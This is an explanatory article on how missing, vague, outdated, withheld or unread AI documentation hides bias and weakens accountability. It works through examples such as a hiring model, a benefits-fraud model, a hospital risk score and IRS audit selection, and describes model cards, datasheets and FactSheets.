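# How gaps in AI documentation hide bias and risk and weaken accountability

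## What is AI documentation, and what counts as a gap in it?

AI documentation is the written records that describe an AI system's purpose, the data that went into it, how well it works and for whom, what has changed since its release, and who is responsible for it. Developers, suppliers and organisations that use these systems write the records for colleagues, customers, regulators and sometimes the public. A documentation gap is information that somebody needs to judge a system but does not have, because nobody wrote it down, because the wording is vague or out of date, because the holder withholds it, or because nobody opened the file it was in.

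Many of the systems that raise questions of fairness give people a score or put them in a category. The ICO's *Definitions*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes the most widely used way of building them, supervised learning. Developers give an algorithm many past examples with the answer attached. An employer might supply ten years of job applications, each labelled with whether the applicant turned out to be a good hire. The algorithm finds patterns that link the details of an application to the label, and the result is a model that scores each new application. The employer can automatically reject everyone below a cut-off, or show the score to a recruiter who also reads the application. People make choices throughout, such as which years of data to use, what counts as a good hire and where to put the cut-off, and an outsider who has only the finished model cannot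 work out most of the reasons for them.

### Bias, disparity, accountability and audit

Suppose the employer's model passes 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women to interview. These are the model's selection rates, and the measured difference between the groups is called a disparity. Bias is a stronger term for a systematic difference in a system's outputs or errors that disadvantages a group without adequate justification.

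*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes two older ideas behind that definition, one statistical and one legal. In statistics, bias is error that consistently pushes results in one direction, unlike random error, which balances out on average. American courts look for disparate treatment, where someone fares worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms one group. As a rule of thumb for hiring, US enforcement agencies treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67, so the model fails this test.

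The ratio alone is not enough to judge whether a system is biased. If only ten men and ten women applied, one person accounts for the whole disparity. With a thousand of each, the gap is about five times its standard error, and chance would almost never produce it. Courts use significance tests to distinguish these cases, though as Schwartz and colleagues note, US federal appeals courts disagree on whether a claimant must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. Equal rates don't prove that a system is fair, either. A disabled applicant can lose a job because their disability prevents them from doing well on the assessment, and a comparison of group averages may miss this. Anyone judging whether a disparity reflects bias therefore needs a written record of how many people the developers tested, how they defined the groups, what the score was meant to predict and how the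 employer justifies using it.

Accountability is the vaguest of these terms in ordinary use. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens regards the possibility of consequences as essential but does not insist on formal penalties, since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still win redress for people. Transparency falls short of accountability because nobody has to examine what an organisation publishes. An employer that posts its test results online is transparent, but accountability requires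 a body that can ask why women do worse, reject the employer's answer and bring about consequences.

AI complicates accountability in practice. A rejected job applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons, but if a model screened the applicant out, the reasons may lie with several people in several companies, and anyone holding them to account depends on what they wrote down. The ICO says an organisation should be no less accountable when it uses AI to help make a decision.

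An audit is one way to test such an account. Someone who did not build or run the system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes the audit from auditability, the conditions that make an audit possible, such as access to data, logs and documents. A company's own audit team can do the audit, but outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors are more credible, but they often arrive after the system is in use, when some of the harm may already have occurred.

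### The main records and where they came from

| Record | What it covers | Who writes it | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset: why and how its makers collected it, what it contains, how others may use it | The dataset's creators | Developers choosing data |
| Model card | A trained model: intended use, test results by group, limits | The model's developer | Other developers, buyers, policymakers |
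| FactSheet | A finished AI product or service | The supplier | The buyer |
| System card | A model together with the safeguards and product around it | The developer | Business customers, researchers, sometimes ordinary users |
| Impact assessment | Likely effects on people's rights or interests | The organisation that plans to build or use the system | Its own decision-makers, regulators, sometimes the public |
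| Register entry | One algorithm in government use | The public body that uses it | Citizens, journalists, legislators |
| Technical file | Design, data, testing and risk controls, as evidence of legal compliance | The company that puts the system on the market | Regulators and certifying bodies |
| Version history and logs | What changed and when; what the system received and produced | Engineers, and the software itself | Engineers, investigators, auditors |

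Most of these forms are recent, and their inventors borrowed them from other industries. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in March 2018, took its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. Later that year, IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) adapted the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. It proposed documenting the whole service because a customer may buy speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis as one product, and parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. It also mentioned the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal for an algorithmic impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that US law requires before large construction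 projects.

In the same year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record with test results broken down by group. The experience of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly motivated the proposal. Commercial recognition systems had failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues observed that such faults were discovered only after the models were in use, and that any existing documentation gave users very little help in judging whether a model suited their purpose.

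All of these documents are claims by the people who write them. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, and the declarations behind the FactSheet typically rest on the supplier's own tests. The proposals aim to make such claims specific enough for someone else to check, rather than to certify them.

Companies quickly began to try out datasheets, with pilots under way in product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM by January 2020. Model cards then spread to the public platforms where developers share models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, reports that the largest platform, Hugging Face, passed one million models in late 2024 and 1.7 million by mid-2025. It also reports that more than half of Hugging Face's repositories have incomplete documentation.

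System cards came later, and the name now covers two kinds of document. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced them as explanations for everyday users, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 of them for systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for documents written for each major model, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls technical reports. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summary tables beside the full documents. The subject matter has widened since Mitchell and colleagues centred the card on results by group. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, covering areas such as biological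 risk, cybersecurity and outside attempts to make the model misbehave. Its wider review of 100 model cards found technical categories on more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often on fewer than half.

Buyers and legislators then began to ask for documentation too. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, describes a federal audit office framework that asks agencies for records of training data, testing, design choices and updates. Many of the companies and groups that wrote to the NTIA thought developers should keep such records, possibly under a legal duty. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation and logs and to be registered in an EU database, although these duties do not apply until December 2027.

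### Five kinds of gap

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and offers the fullest evidence on how documentation fails in practice. The failures it describes fall into five kinds, and the hiring model can illustrate each.

Some information is never written down. The team that built the model did not record why it treated two years in post as the mark of a good hire, and the engineer who chose that measure has left. A court order or freedom of information request won't help, because no record exists. An auditor with access can still run the model and measure selection rates, but this won't reveal the team's reasoning. Winecoff and Bogen report that staff forget details they do not note at the time and that later reconstruction is slow and error-prone. The only good remedy is to document decisions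 during the work, which takes staff time and managers who value it. Staff often regard documentation as less relevant to their promotion than work on the product.

Documentation can also be too vague to be useful. "We tested the model thoroughly for fairness" doesn't specify the groups, the measure or the number of people. Some of this vagueness comes from haste, when staff under pressure copy text from another system's record or leave questions blank. Discomfort with the questions also contributes. When Gebru and colleagues tried out their datasheet, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. The researchers therefore spread them across the form and worded every question to discourage a yes or no answer. Better questions can reduce vagueness, but they help less with jargon, which may be exact to a data scientist and useless to a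 personnel manager. Writing a separate version for each kind of reader may solve that problem.

Records that were accurate when written can also go out of date. A model card may describe the model as it stood in January, even though the supplier retrained it in June. It helps to tie each record to a numbered version of the system and to require an update to the record whenever the system changes. Old versions of the record need keeping too, because someone may contest a decision years later. The NTIA collected suggestions for how long to keep them, ranging from three years after a system's retirement to at least seven. Software can update test figures automatically, but it has trouble supplying the reasons behind a design decision. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the parts people must write by hand are often crucial for judging harm and may be the most likely to go out of date. Gebru and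 colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the writer to stop and think.

Another gap arises when a supplier has information but withholds it. For example, a supplier may have selection rates for men and women but refuse to show them to the employer, calling them a trade secret. Training and templates can't fix this. The employer needs a contract clause giving it access, and a regulator needs the legal power to demand the documentation. Some secrecy is reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues did not want model cards to force companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. Giving an auditor confidential access can address much of this concern, but the public then has to rely on the auditor's word.

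Finally, a good record can go unread. The manager who uses the model for part-time posts has never opened the card, which warns against that use on page nine. Winecoff and Bogen found that many practitioners glance at documentation and then ask a colleague, which works only while the colleague is available. People who read documentation may still misunderstand it. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which non-technical staff used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion failed to identify the model's basic purpose. Someone needs the job of reading the record, enough training to understand it, and the authority to stop a use that it rules out.

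These remedies can work against one another. Adding detail to fix vagueness makes a document longer, and the technical reports on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can already exceed 50 pages. A duty to publish may make writers more guarded, and Winecoff and Bogen think it plausible that staff hesitate to record possible harms for fear of legal or public relations trouble if outsiders see the file. Outsiders may also find it hard to choose a remedy. When results by group are missing, the developer may never have run the test or may have withheld the results, and usually only someone with access to the internal files can find out which.

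## How can a missing record hide bias and other risks?

Suppose a benefits office receives 11,000 applications and uses a model to flag possible fraud for staff to investigate. The model wrongly flags 650 of the 10,000 honest applicants, and the office publishes only this error rate, 6.5%. The office's other records determine how much anyone can learn from that figure.

### Results by group

The applicants belong to two groups. The model flags 450 of the 9,000 honest applicants in Group A, or 5%, and 200 of the 1,000 in Group B, or 20%. An honest person in B is therefore four times as likely to face an investigation. The overall rate of 6.5% hides this difference because nine in ten honest applicants belong to A. The office has no disaggregated evaluation, which would give test results separately for each group, so nobody can tell whether the errors fall more heavily on B.

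We can calculate the other common measures by assuming that one in eleven applicants in each group is dishonest and that the model catches 60% of them.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Dishonest applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Dishonest applicants flagged | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 23.6% | 11.4% |
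| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Precision | 54.5% | 23.1% | 48% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of a group's honest members that the model flags. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, writes it as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), where Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the person, Y = 0 means the person is honest, and A = a means the person belongs to group a. Precision, which the UK benefits department calls the true discovery rate, is the share of flagged cases that prove correct.

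These measures require different records. The office can calculate selection rates from its flags and a list of who belongs to which group. It also needs the outcome of every investigation to calculate precision. The false positive rate is the hardest to calculate because it depends on how many of the uninvestigated applicants are honest. The office can estimate that number only by checking a random sample of them.

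One measure can't replace another. If B had 400 dishonest applicants instead of 100, and the model again caught 60% of them, precision would be 54.5% in both groups, but an honest applicant in B would still be four times as likely as one in A to come under suspicion.

A report that gives only the gap between groups can also mislead. The office could close its gap by wrongly flagging 20% of honest applicants in A, which would help nobody in B. Tomar found a similar problem in tests on US census data. A method that sets a separate cut-off for each group narrowed the gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off group. Part of that fall occurred because the method aimed at a different measure of accuracy, but accuracy on that measure also fell, by 5.7 points for the population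 and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

Separate tables of error rates by sex and by age can also hide bias against groups defined by both. For example, a model might be tested on four equally large groups of honest people: younger men, younger women, older men and older women. If it wrongly flags 10% of the younger men and 10% of the older women but nobody else, its false positive rate is 5% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, so neither table would show a difference.

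Staff who use a system every day are unlikely to notice such patterns unaided. Clinicians, for example, see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge rates across a population. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Its false positive rate was only 17%, but most patients don't have sepsis, so false alarms far outnumbered true ones.

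Researchers often have the data to compare a model's errors across groups but don't make the comparison. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that 30 never mentioned attributes such as race, ethnicity or disability. Many had collected social and demographic data or split their samples by sex, but none examined whether the model's errors fell disproportionately on one group. Researchers who study bias concentrate on a few traits. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias and found that 80% dealt with gender, 30% with race or ethnicity and 13% with nationality. A developer who relies on published tests may therefore find many results for women but none for migrants.

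Bias can stay hidden because even a small record is missing. *Access Denied* (2025) describes auditors who received only tables of correct and incorrect outputs for each group, with no access to the model or the data it used. Their analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against a government.

### Group membership

Nobody can produce such a table without knowing who belongs to each group. Suppose the benefits office knows the group of only ten honest applicants in B, and the model flagged two of them. The measured rate is still 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3% to 56%, which includes A's rate of 5%. If B's true rate were also 5%, chance alone would produce two or more flags among ten people about 9% of the time. With data on all 1,000 honest applicants in B,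 the interval narrows to between 18% and 23%.

The office therefore can't show whether B fares worse. Reporting that it "found no significant difference" would be true but would tell readers almost nothing about fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals, a common method based on repeatedly resampling the data, are unreliable for extremely small samples. Auditors often leave very small groups out. Tomar, for example, excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. This is statistically sensible, but readers need to know which groups the auditor excluded.

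The ten people may also differ from everyone else in B. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that people may reasonably hesitate to disclose their sexual orientation, for example, so those who volunteer it are not a random sample. The same paper notes that a US credit law originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data to prevent deliberate discrimination, and that privacy rules can stop one government agency from sharing data with another. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which concerns the Dutch checks on student grants, notes that the EU's AI Act may allow an exception where the data is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but that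 it remains unclear how the two laws interact.

Leaving a trait out of a model does not remove its effects, because other details, alone or together, can act as a proxy for it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on race or use race to choose whom to audit, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from the 2014 tax year, and estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. Because these estimates are imperfect, they calculated upper and lower limits for the disparity, and they tested their assumptions on taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

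Auditors can therefore sometimes work around missing group data, but here it took a team with confidential access to a whole country's tax returns. Tomar gives a different reason not to overstate the problem. He hid group labels from several methods for making a model fairer and checked whether the audit then recommended a different method. It did in 37.3% of comparisons. When he kept all the labels and reran the audit with different random settings and samples, the recommendation changed in 53.8%. However, Tomar always kept the labels for measuring the results, so his finding concerns which remedy an auditor would choose. It is little help to an office that can't measure B's error rate in the first place.

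### What the model learned to predict

Developers have to choose something measurable for a model to predict, and it may differ from what the model's users care about. If developers don't record this target, a buyer can't ask whether it suits the purpose. Test results usually won't reveal the problem, because developers tend to test a model against the same target.

The best-known example is the commercial software that American hospitals used in the 2010s to choose patients for programmes that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at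 one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race, and it accurately predicted what a patient's care would cost over the following year. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination as likely reasons. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.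 The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients were 19.2% of those who joined the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

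The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the software, and called on Optum to stop using it or produce evidence against the study. UnitedHealth had responded to the study by saying that the model was highly predictive of cost and was only one of many factors in choosing patients. The researchers had agreed that it predicted cost well, but they attributed the bias to using cost as the target.

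The target was known within the industry. An actuarial society had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. But outside researchers rarely see a commercial system's inputs, outputs and target together, and Obermeyer and colleagues say they could only have guessed at the cause without all three. A record of the target lets people compare it with need, but someone still has to make the comparison, which needn't be a large undertaking. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patient records, 3% of the available data, to identify which of the three targets was least biased, though the analysis required data on the patients' race.

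The wrong target can also direct extra care to patients who benefit less from it. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* tested whether the patients with the greatest needs gain most from extra care, as hospitals had assumed. Among people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes, care teams that prioritised patients by likely benefit instead of by risk achieved meaningfully fewer acute care visits.

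### Population, intended use and versions

A test result may not apply to people who differ from those in the test. In group A, the benefits office's model has a precision of 54.5%. Suppose a second office buys it, and only 1% of its 10,000 applicants are dishonest. The model still flags 60% of dishonest applicants and 5% of honest ones, so it flags 60 people correctly and 495 wrongly. Its precision falls to about 11%, although the model is the same. If the supplier quotes the 54.5% without describing the people tested, the second office can't tell whether the figure applies to its own applicants.

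A description of the training data might also help explain the 20% error rate in group B. The developers may have had very few examples from B, or they may have had plenty and the cause lies elsewhere. But describing the sample may not be enough. Of the 35 studies in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, 23 explained their sampling and missing data in moderate or extensive detail but did not discuss what the exclusions meant for fairness. Some noted that they had excluded severely affected patients or had little data on people with weakened immune systems, though errors may matter most for these groups.

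The intended use matters because the same mistake can have different consequences. A false flag from a model built to decide who receives a reminder letter takes up a few minutes of an honest applicant's time. If an office uses that model to suspend payments instead, the same error may leave the applicant unable to pay the rent. Without a statement of intended use, staff who object have nothing to cite, and the supplier can later say that it never meant the model for that purpose.

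Even a complete description applies only to one version of a model. Suppose that by June the model wrongly flags 350 honest applicants in A and 300 in B. The overall rate is still 6.5%, but B's rate has risen from 20% to 30%. An office that tracks results by group will notice the rise, but it needs a version history to explain it. The supplier may have retrained the model, a manager may have lowered the cut-off, or the applicants may have changed while the model stayed the same, which is called drift. Returning to the earlier version could reverse the effect of retraining, but it would not correct drift. Without regular checks, such faults can last a long time. Nobody noticed the errors in a Dutch probation algorithm for seven years.

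The IRS uses AI models to choose some of the tax returns for its research audits, which measure how much tax people fail to pay. *Tax Gap* (2024), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the finished technical documents included an instruction to split the data before running the models but did not specify how. The documents also didn't explain how or when to update the models. An analyst therefore couldn't run the models independently or be sure of following the same process as in earlier years. Officials said they regarded the project as a pilot, although the IRS had stopped using its previous sampling method after the 2019 tax year. GAO's concern was consistency, and it did not present these gaps as evidence of bias.

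Other IRS models choose ordinary returns for audit. According to IRS management, one of them allowed 14 staff to move from sorting returns to examining them, which could bring in about $26.1 million more tax a year. But *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), found no established process for evaluating whether the models performed better than the methods they replaced. The IRS couldn't readily show whether they had improved its audits. By August 2025, the IRS had filled most of the gaps GAO had found in the research models' documentation and had listed types of return for which those models were unsuitable. It had paused work on a process for validating them because of other priorities.

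### Reasons and owners

To judge whether a disparity is bias, an auditor also needs to know why the benefits office chose its target and cut-off. If nobody recorded the reason at the time, staff may give one later, but it is hard to tell whether that reason guided the decision or whether staff are only using it to defend the decision.

The disparity in tax audits shows how much can depend on such a choice. Much of it arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS's main programme for auditing them looked for people who had claimed too much credit. In simulations, Elzayn and colleagues found that this aim led to Black claimants being audited at a higher rate than others. When they changed the aim to finding the most unpaid tax of any kind, the model selected Black claimants at a lower rate than others. The claimants with the most unpaid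 tax had often underreported large business incomes and were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which affected the credit.

There are arguments for either aim, because looking for all unpaid tax would uncover more of it but make each audit cost more. The IRS published the programme's general aim but kept the details of its selection methods confidential, partly to stop people from gaming them. A written record of the alternatives the IRS considered would let an auditor with confidential access ask whether the agency knew about the racial disparity and why it thought the savings justified the disparity. GAO found a gap of this kind in the records for the research models. Draft documents argued for several designs, but officials had not recorded which ones they chose or how they set the risk levels for sorting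 returns. They did so only after GAO recommended it, several years after the models came into use.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on what the records show. A caseworker in the benefits office may notice that most of the people from group B she investigates are honest. If no document names the person who can change the cut-off or suspend the model, she may complain to her manager, who asks the software team, which refers the manager to the supplier. GAO found that the IRS had not documented who was responsible for each step of choosing returns with its research models. The IRS drafted a list of names in April 2024, while reviewing GAO's draft report.

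According to the same audit, IRS researchers had used a statistical technique to estimate how much unpaid tax auditors missed, which raised one estimate of underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. The researchers told GAO that they gave the audit divisions no feedback on where auditors might be missing unpaid tax, and officials in the division that carried out the audits were unfamiliar with the technique. An organisation also can't assign an owner to a system it has forgotten to list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS's inventory of its AI applications was incomplete.

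### When flagged cases become training data

These gaps do more damage together when an organisation trains its next model on the results of the last one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which earlier predictions influence decisions and those decisions determine the data used to train the next model.

In the benefits office, about 9% of applicants in each group are dishonest. Suppose the office never recorded how its investigations ended, and the team that builds the next model treats every flagged case as fraud. In the training data, 10% of A and 24% of B will then appear dishonest. The new model is likely to flag even more people in B, which will make B look even worse in the next round of data.

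Recording the outcomes would help, but dishonest applicants the model misses would still count as honest. Suppose the new model catches 80% of the dishonest applicants in B and only 50% of those in A, because it applies more scrutiny to B. Investigators will confirm fraud among 7.3% of B and 4.5% of A, although the true rates are still identical. Obermeyer and colleagues note a similar problem in policing, where recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups.

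Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply in time, it generally rejects the claim it questioned. Elzayn and colleagues note that poorer households may find it harder to understand the letter or obtain the right documents. In a training file that recorded only whether the IRS had changed the tax bill, an unanswered letter would look the same as a proven mistake.

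Testing the new model may not expose any of this. The test data often comes from the same files, so the new model could look accurate because it agrees with the old one. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) found that adding a system's own results to its training data widens gaps in whom the data represents, and that adding them to the test data reinforces bias in the evaluation.

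Feedback can also remove people from the data. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain nothing that could prove a rejection wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes speech recognition that works poorly for non-native speakers. If they stop using it, the developers receive recordings only from native speakers. Complaints and errors may then both fall while the product gets worse for everyone who left.

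Good documentation would give the benefits office several chances to break the loop. If the first team had written down what a flag meant, the second would know not to treat it as proof of fraud. They would learn from a description of the data that staff had investigated only flagged applicants, and they could use a version history to trace the rise in B's error rate to the retraining. They would still need an owner with the authority to stop using the data.

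They would also need some cases that the model did not choose. Elzayn and colleagues could compare different audit policies because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 taxpayers at random. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use the results of past audits to monitor and improve its selection models, which it had trained on current returns without those results. That would help the IRS learn whether the models work, but it could also create a feedback loop unless staff record how each return was selected and keep auditing some at random. GAO reports that the random research audits once included more than 2,500 returns a year claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, and now include fewer than 500. Anyone who repeats the study of racial disparities will have much less data on people who claim the credit, the group in which the disparity was greatest.

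## What do model cards and datasheets ask for, and when can a fairness claim be checked?

Model cards, datasheets and FactSheets are sets of questions for developers and suppliers. Most of the questions concern a fault that could stay hidden if the answer weren't recorded. Other people can test a precise answer if they have access to the system and suitable test data.

### The model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine parts.

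| Part | What the developer writes | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | Test results that belong to an earlier version |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Use for a purpose nobody tested |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect results, and which of them the developer tested | A group the developer had reason to worry about but left out |
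| Metrics | Measures, cut-off and method for estimating uncertainty, with reasons | A measure or cut-off that flatters the model |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them | Test subjects unlike the people the model will judge |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups | Too few examples from one group |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | High error rates behind a good overall figure |
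| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, foreseeable harms, steps to reduce them | Risks the developer knew about and the buyer did not |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed | An untested group that readers assume is fine |

The researchers filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Under "factors", they listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity as things that might affect its accuracy. They tested only gender and age, because the public dataset they used had no labels for the rest. They gave this reason in the card and repeated under "caveats" that race and skin type were missing, so readers can tell that the model's accuracy on darker skin is unknown.

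At a cut-off of 0.5, the model's "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed their smiles more often. The researchers concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments, where detecting smiles matters more than detecting their absence, but might not suit a diverse audience.

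The second example card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity, and compares the first and fifth versions. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some of its users had already found. Version 5 did much better. The card uses a form of AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments across all possible cut-offs. A website can't work out from this how many harmless comments it would block at its own cut-off.

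Mitchell and colleagues ask for results on combinations of traits partly because of a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men in its factories. The judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

The model card has no separate prompt for two of the faults described earlier, the choice of target and ownership. Both example cards include the meaning of the labels, but the template doesn't prompt developers to state what the model learned to predict, so the developer of the hospital software could have completed all nine parts without mentioning cost. The card lists the model's developer and a contact, but has no space for the person in the benefits office who can change the cut-off.

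### Datasheets, data statements and FactSheets

A datasheet can cover the target. Gebru and colleagues sorted their questions into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset, and they want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data.

The motivation questions cover who made the dataset, why, and who funded it. The answers can reveal that a developer is reusing data from an unrelated project. The composition questions cover what each entry represents, what label it carries, whether the entries are a sample of a larger set, and how many people belong to each group. This section would expose the hospital software's use of cost, or a group with only ten members. In the collection section, the creators explain whether they observed each fact, asked people for it or inferred it, and whether anyone verified it. A benefits office that answered honestly would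 have to disclose that its "fraud" label came from an earlier model's flags.

The fourth group of questions covers cleaning and labelling. For example, a team may have deleted every applicant with an incomplete file. The questions on uses cover tasks to avoid and anything that could lead to unfair treatment. Those on distribution cover licences and other restrictions on who may use the data, and those on maintenance cover who corrects errors and what happens to old versions. The maintenance answers help a developer find out whether it trained a model on data that the dataset's creators have since corrected.

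On a lawyer's advice, Gebru and colleagues replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. Creators now say whether they notified people about the data collection and reproduce the wording of the notice, which outsiders can check more easily than an assurance of compliance. Some questions will still have no good answer. For example, nobody has demographic details for each employee in the Enron emails, a widely used collection from a collapsed energy company, though figures exist for the workforce as a whole.

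Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for text and speech datasets in 2018. According to *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022), it includes why the creators chose the texts, which variety of a language they contain, and who the speakers and the annotators (the people who label the data) were. In one dataset the paper cites, the annotators were three students and a faculty member, all white Europeans aged 25 to 40 who spoke Danish or German as their first language. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) explains that annotators' social position affects how they interpret the material. Four people with similar backgrounds may agree on the meaning of a slang word that other speakers would label differently, and readers could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

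FactSheets cover the finished product. Arnold and colleagues group their questions under purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and models). For the safety questions about fairness, the supplier explains how it checked for bias, what it did about any it found, and how the correction affected other measures of performance. It also explains how it tests for drift. The answers on lineage should let an auditor work out which version produced a past decision. Suppliers may add test results to a FactSheet but not remove any, which makes it harder to hide a bad result.

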